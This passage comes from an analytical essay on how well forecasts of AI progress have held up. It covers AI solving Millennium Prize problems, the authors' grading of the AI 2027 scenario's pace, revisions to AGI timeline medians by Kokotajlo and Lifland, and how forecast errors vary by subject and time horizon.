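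Grace and colleagues' survey question strictly limits human help, but it counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not quite fit, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Anthropic's Claude for much of the way. The Navier–Stokes solution fits better. According to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found it in 88 hours, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished human work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Unless "input" is read very strictly, AI reached the milestone about three years after the survey, far earlier than the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance. One early result doesn't prove that the respondents were badly calibrated, but the tournament's forecasts erred in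 the same direction.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires both that the AI work independently and that a journal approve the solution. Only 17 people had answered it, and their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of success before 2030, so they considered an early success quite possible.

The experts' 10 percent forecast for 2027 will score well even though AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems with a year to spare, because the panel's question counts a solution only once the Clay Institute recognises it. Recognition requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so no solution from the autumn of 2026 can count before the autumn of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, who read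 these rules before answering. He put 2 percent on 2027, mainly because of them, and 40 percent on 2030. Even 2030 is uncertain, since the one earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication.

Experts who gave low figures had different reasons, and scoring their forecasts will not distinguish between them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), some pointed to the two-year rule, while others argued that present systems could not produce the necessary concepts without entirely new designs. Those who cited the rule were right about it and may have had no particular view of AI. The argument about new designs is now in doubt, however well the forecasts based on it score.

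In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that a solution to one of the problems was 12 to 18 months away. Many of those who gave high figures relied on this statement, while sceptics dismissed it as corporate talk. The forecast was wrong about which company would find the solution, and it was early by about two months.

### How close *AI 2027* came

*AI 2027* contains many checkable predictions, but because it tells a single story, it doesn't assign them probabilities. Its authors instead grade it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, a change that takes 12 months in the story would take 16 in reality.

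In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put AI progress at about 65 percent of the pace the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. In August the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

The authors did the grading themselves, and the result depends on choices they had to make:

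- Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent in the first grading. Averaging individual predictions gave 75 percent, or 84 percent for the median, because seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule.
- Coding time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.
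- The August grading dropped some expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a clear miss, with 85 percent predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and 74.5 percent achieved. The two headline figures are therefore not strictly comparable.

The authors disclosed all of this and listed their failures. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritises computing power by mid-2026, but they saw no sign that it had. Their largest numerical error was on public attention. The poll they had chosen showed no rise, though they suspect that a better measure would have. The scenario also puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap in 2025 was two months at most. Other predictions were closer. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, and Chinese models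 were about four months behind on the ECI, against six in the scenario.

An outsider has since built the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which shows the evidence for and against each prediction. It is a useful check on the authors, but it uses their own grading as one reference point.

### How the authors' dates moved

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their median dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table combines the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) with its later updates.

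| Date of forecast | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | — | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | — | — |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | — | — | November 2027 | January 2030 |
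| November 2026 | — | — | probably by end of 2027 | probably by end of 2027 |

Newspapers exaggerated the first swing, because several compared the scenario's 2027 date with medians published months later.

Some drift towards later dates is normal as time passes without AGI arriving. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability of arrival evenly over the ten years from 2026 to 2035, so that the median is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes with no arrival and no other news, the median moves half a year, to the middle of 2031. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by more than two years in nine months, so most of that change must have come from new evidence or from rethinking the earlier forecast.

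Good forecasters revise their estimates, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. By this standard, Lifland's record before *AI 2027* is more worrying than the revisions after it. From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031, getting earlier each time. Revisions since then have gone in both directions. Lifland had at first discounted short timelines on the grounds that people drawn to AI safety are biased towards them, and seems to have given up that discount too slowly.

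The size of the last revision is also less damning than it looks, because a calibrated forecaster could fairly often make one as large. Interpolating between the dates in Lifland's August forecast gives about a 20 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and by November the figure was above 50 percent. If a forecaster is calibrated, half of the events that reach 50 percent go on to happen. So at most 40 percent of the events that start at 20 percent can reach 50 percent, because if more did, more than 20 percent would happen.

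The reasons for the revisions matter more than their size. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, mostly because of new evidence that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Lifland moved his date to 2033 in July 2025 partly because of a correction to the model, so the April 2025 date had been wrong even on the evidence available at the time. The stated distribution also does not excuse November's speed-up in AI research, because even the group's most aggressive model had given it a probability of less than 4 percent.

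### Errors by kind and by distance

Sorted by subject, the errors do not all point the same way.

| Kind of forecast | About a year ahead | Three years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Close in 2025 | Much too low in the 2022 tournament |
| Research mathematics | Somewhat too low for 2026 | Much too low in the 2023 survey |
| AI companies' revenue | Half the true figure in the 2025 survey, slightly low in *AI 2027* | No score yet |
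| Public and government reaction | Too high for public concern, too early for China | No score yet |
| Growth and employment across the economy | No score yet | Due from 2030 |

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do and how much customers will pay for it, and to overestimate how quickly the public and governments react. This pattern is based on only a handful of forecasting questions, but it is a reason to be wary of any timeline that depends on a political response by a certain date, including one that relies on governments to slow AI down.

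Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy as a whole have no track record. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median member of each of five groups, from economists to AI company staff, expected American growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2030, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2 percent. High revenue at three companies in 2025 is almost no evidence of whether the 2.5 percent forecast is right.

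Success at forecasting one year ahead is weak evidence that a ten-year forecast will be right, partly because errors compound. A forecaster who expected AI revenue to triple in 2025, when it grew 4.8-fold, was too low by a factor of 1.6. Repeated every year for ten years, that error grows to a factor of about 100. Neither growth rate could last that long, so a ten-year forecast depends mostly on when growth slows, and a one-year test doesn't measure how well a forecaster can predict that. The same problem applies to forecasts of advanced AI. Progress over the next year mostly follows the current trend, but the date of AGI may depend on whether AI speeds up its own development, whether funding continues and what governments do.

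The available data also show no clear link between the two skills. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. One reason is that someone can expect high benchmark scores and still doubt that they bring HLMI much closer. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

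Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, eight years after the participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.
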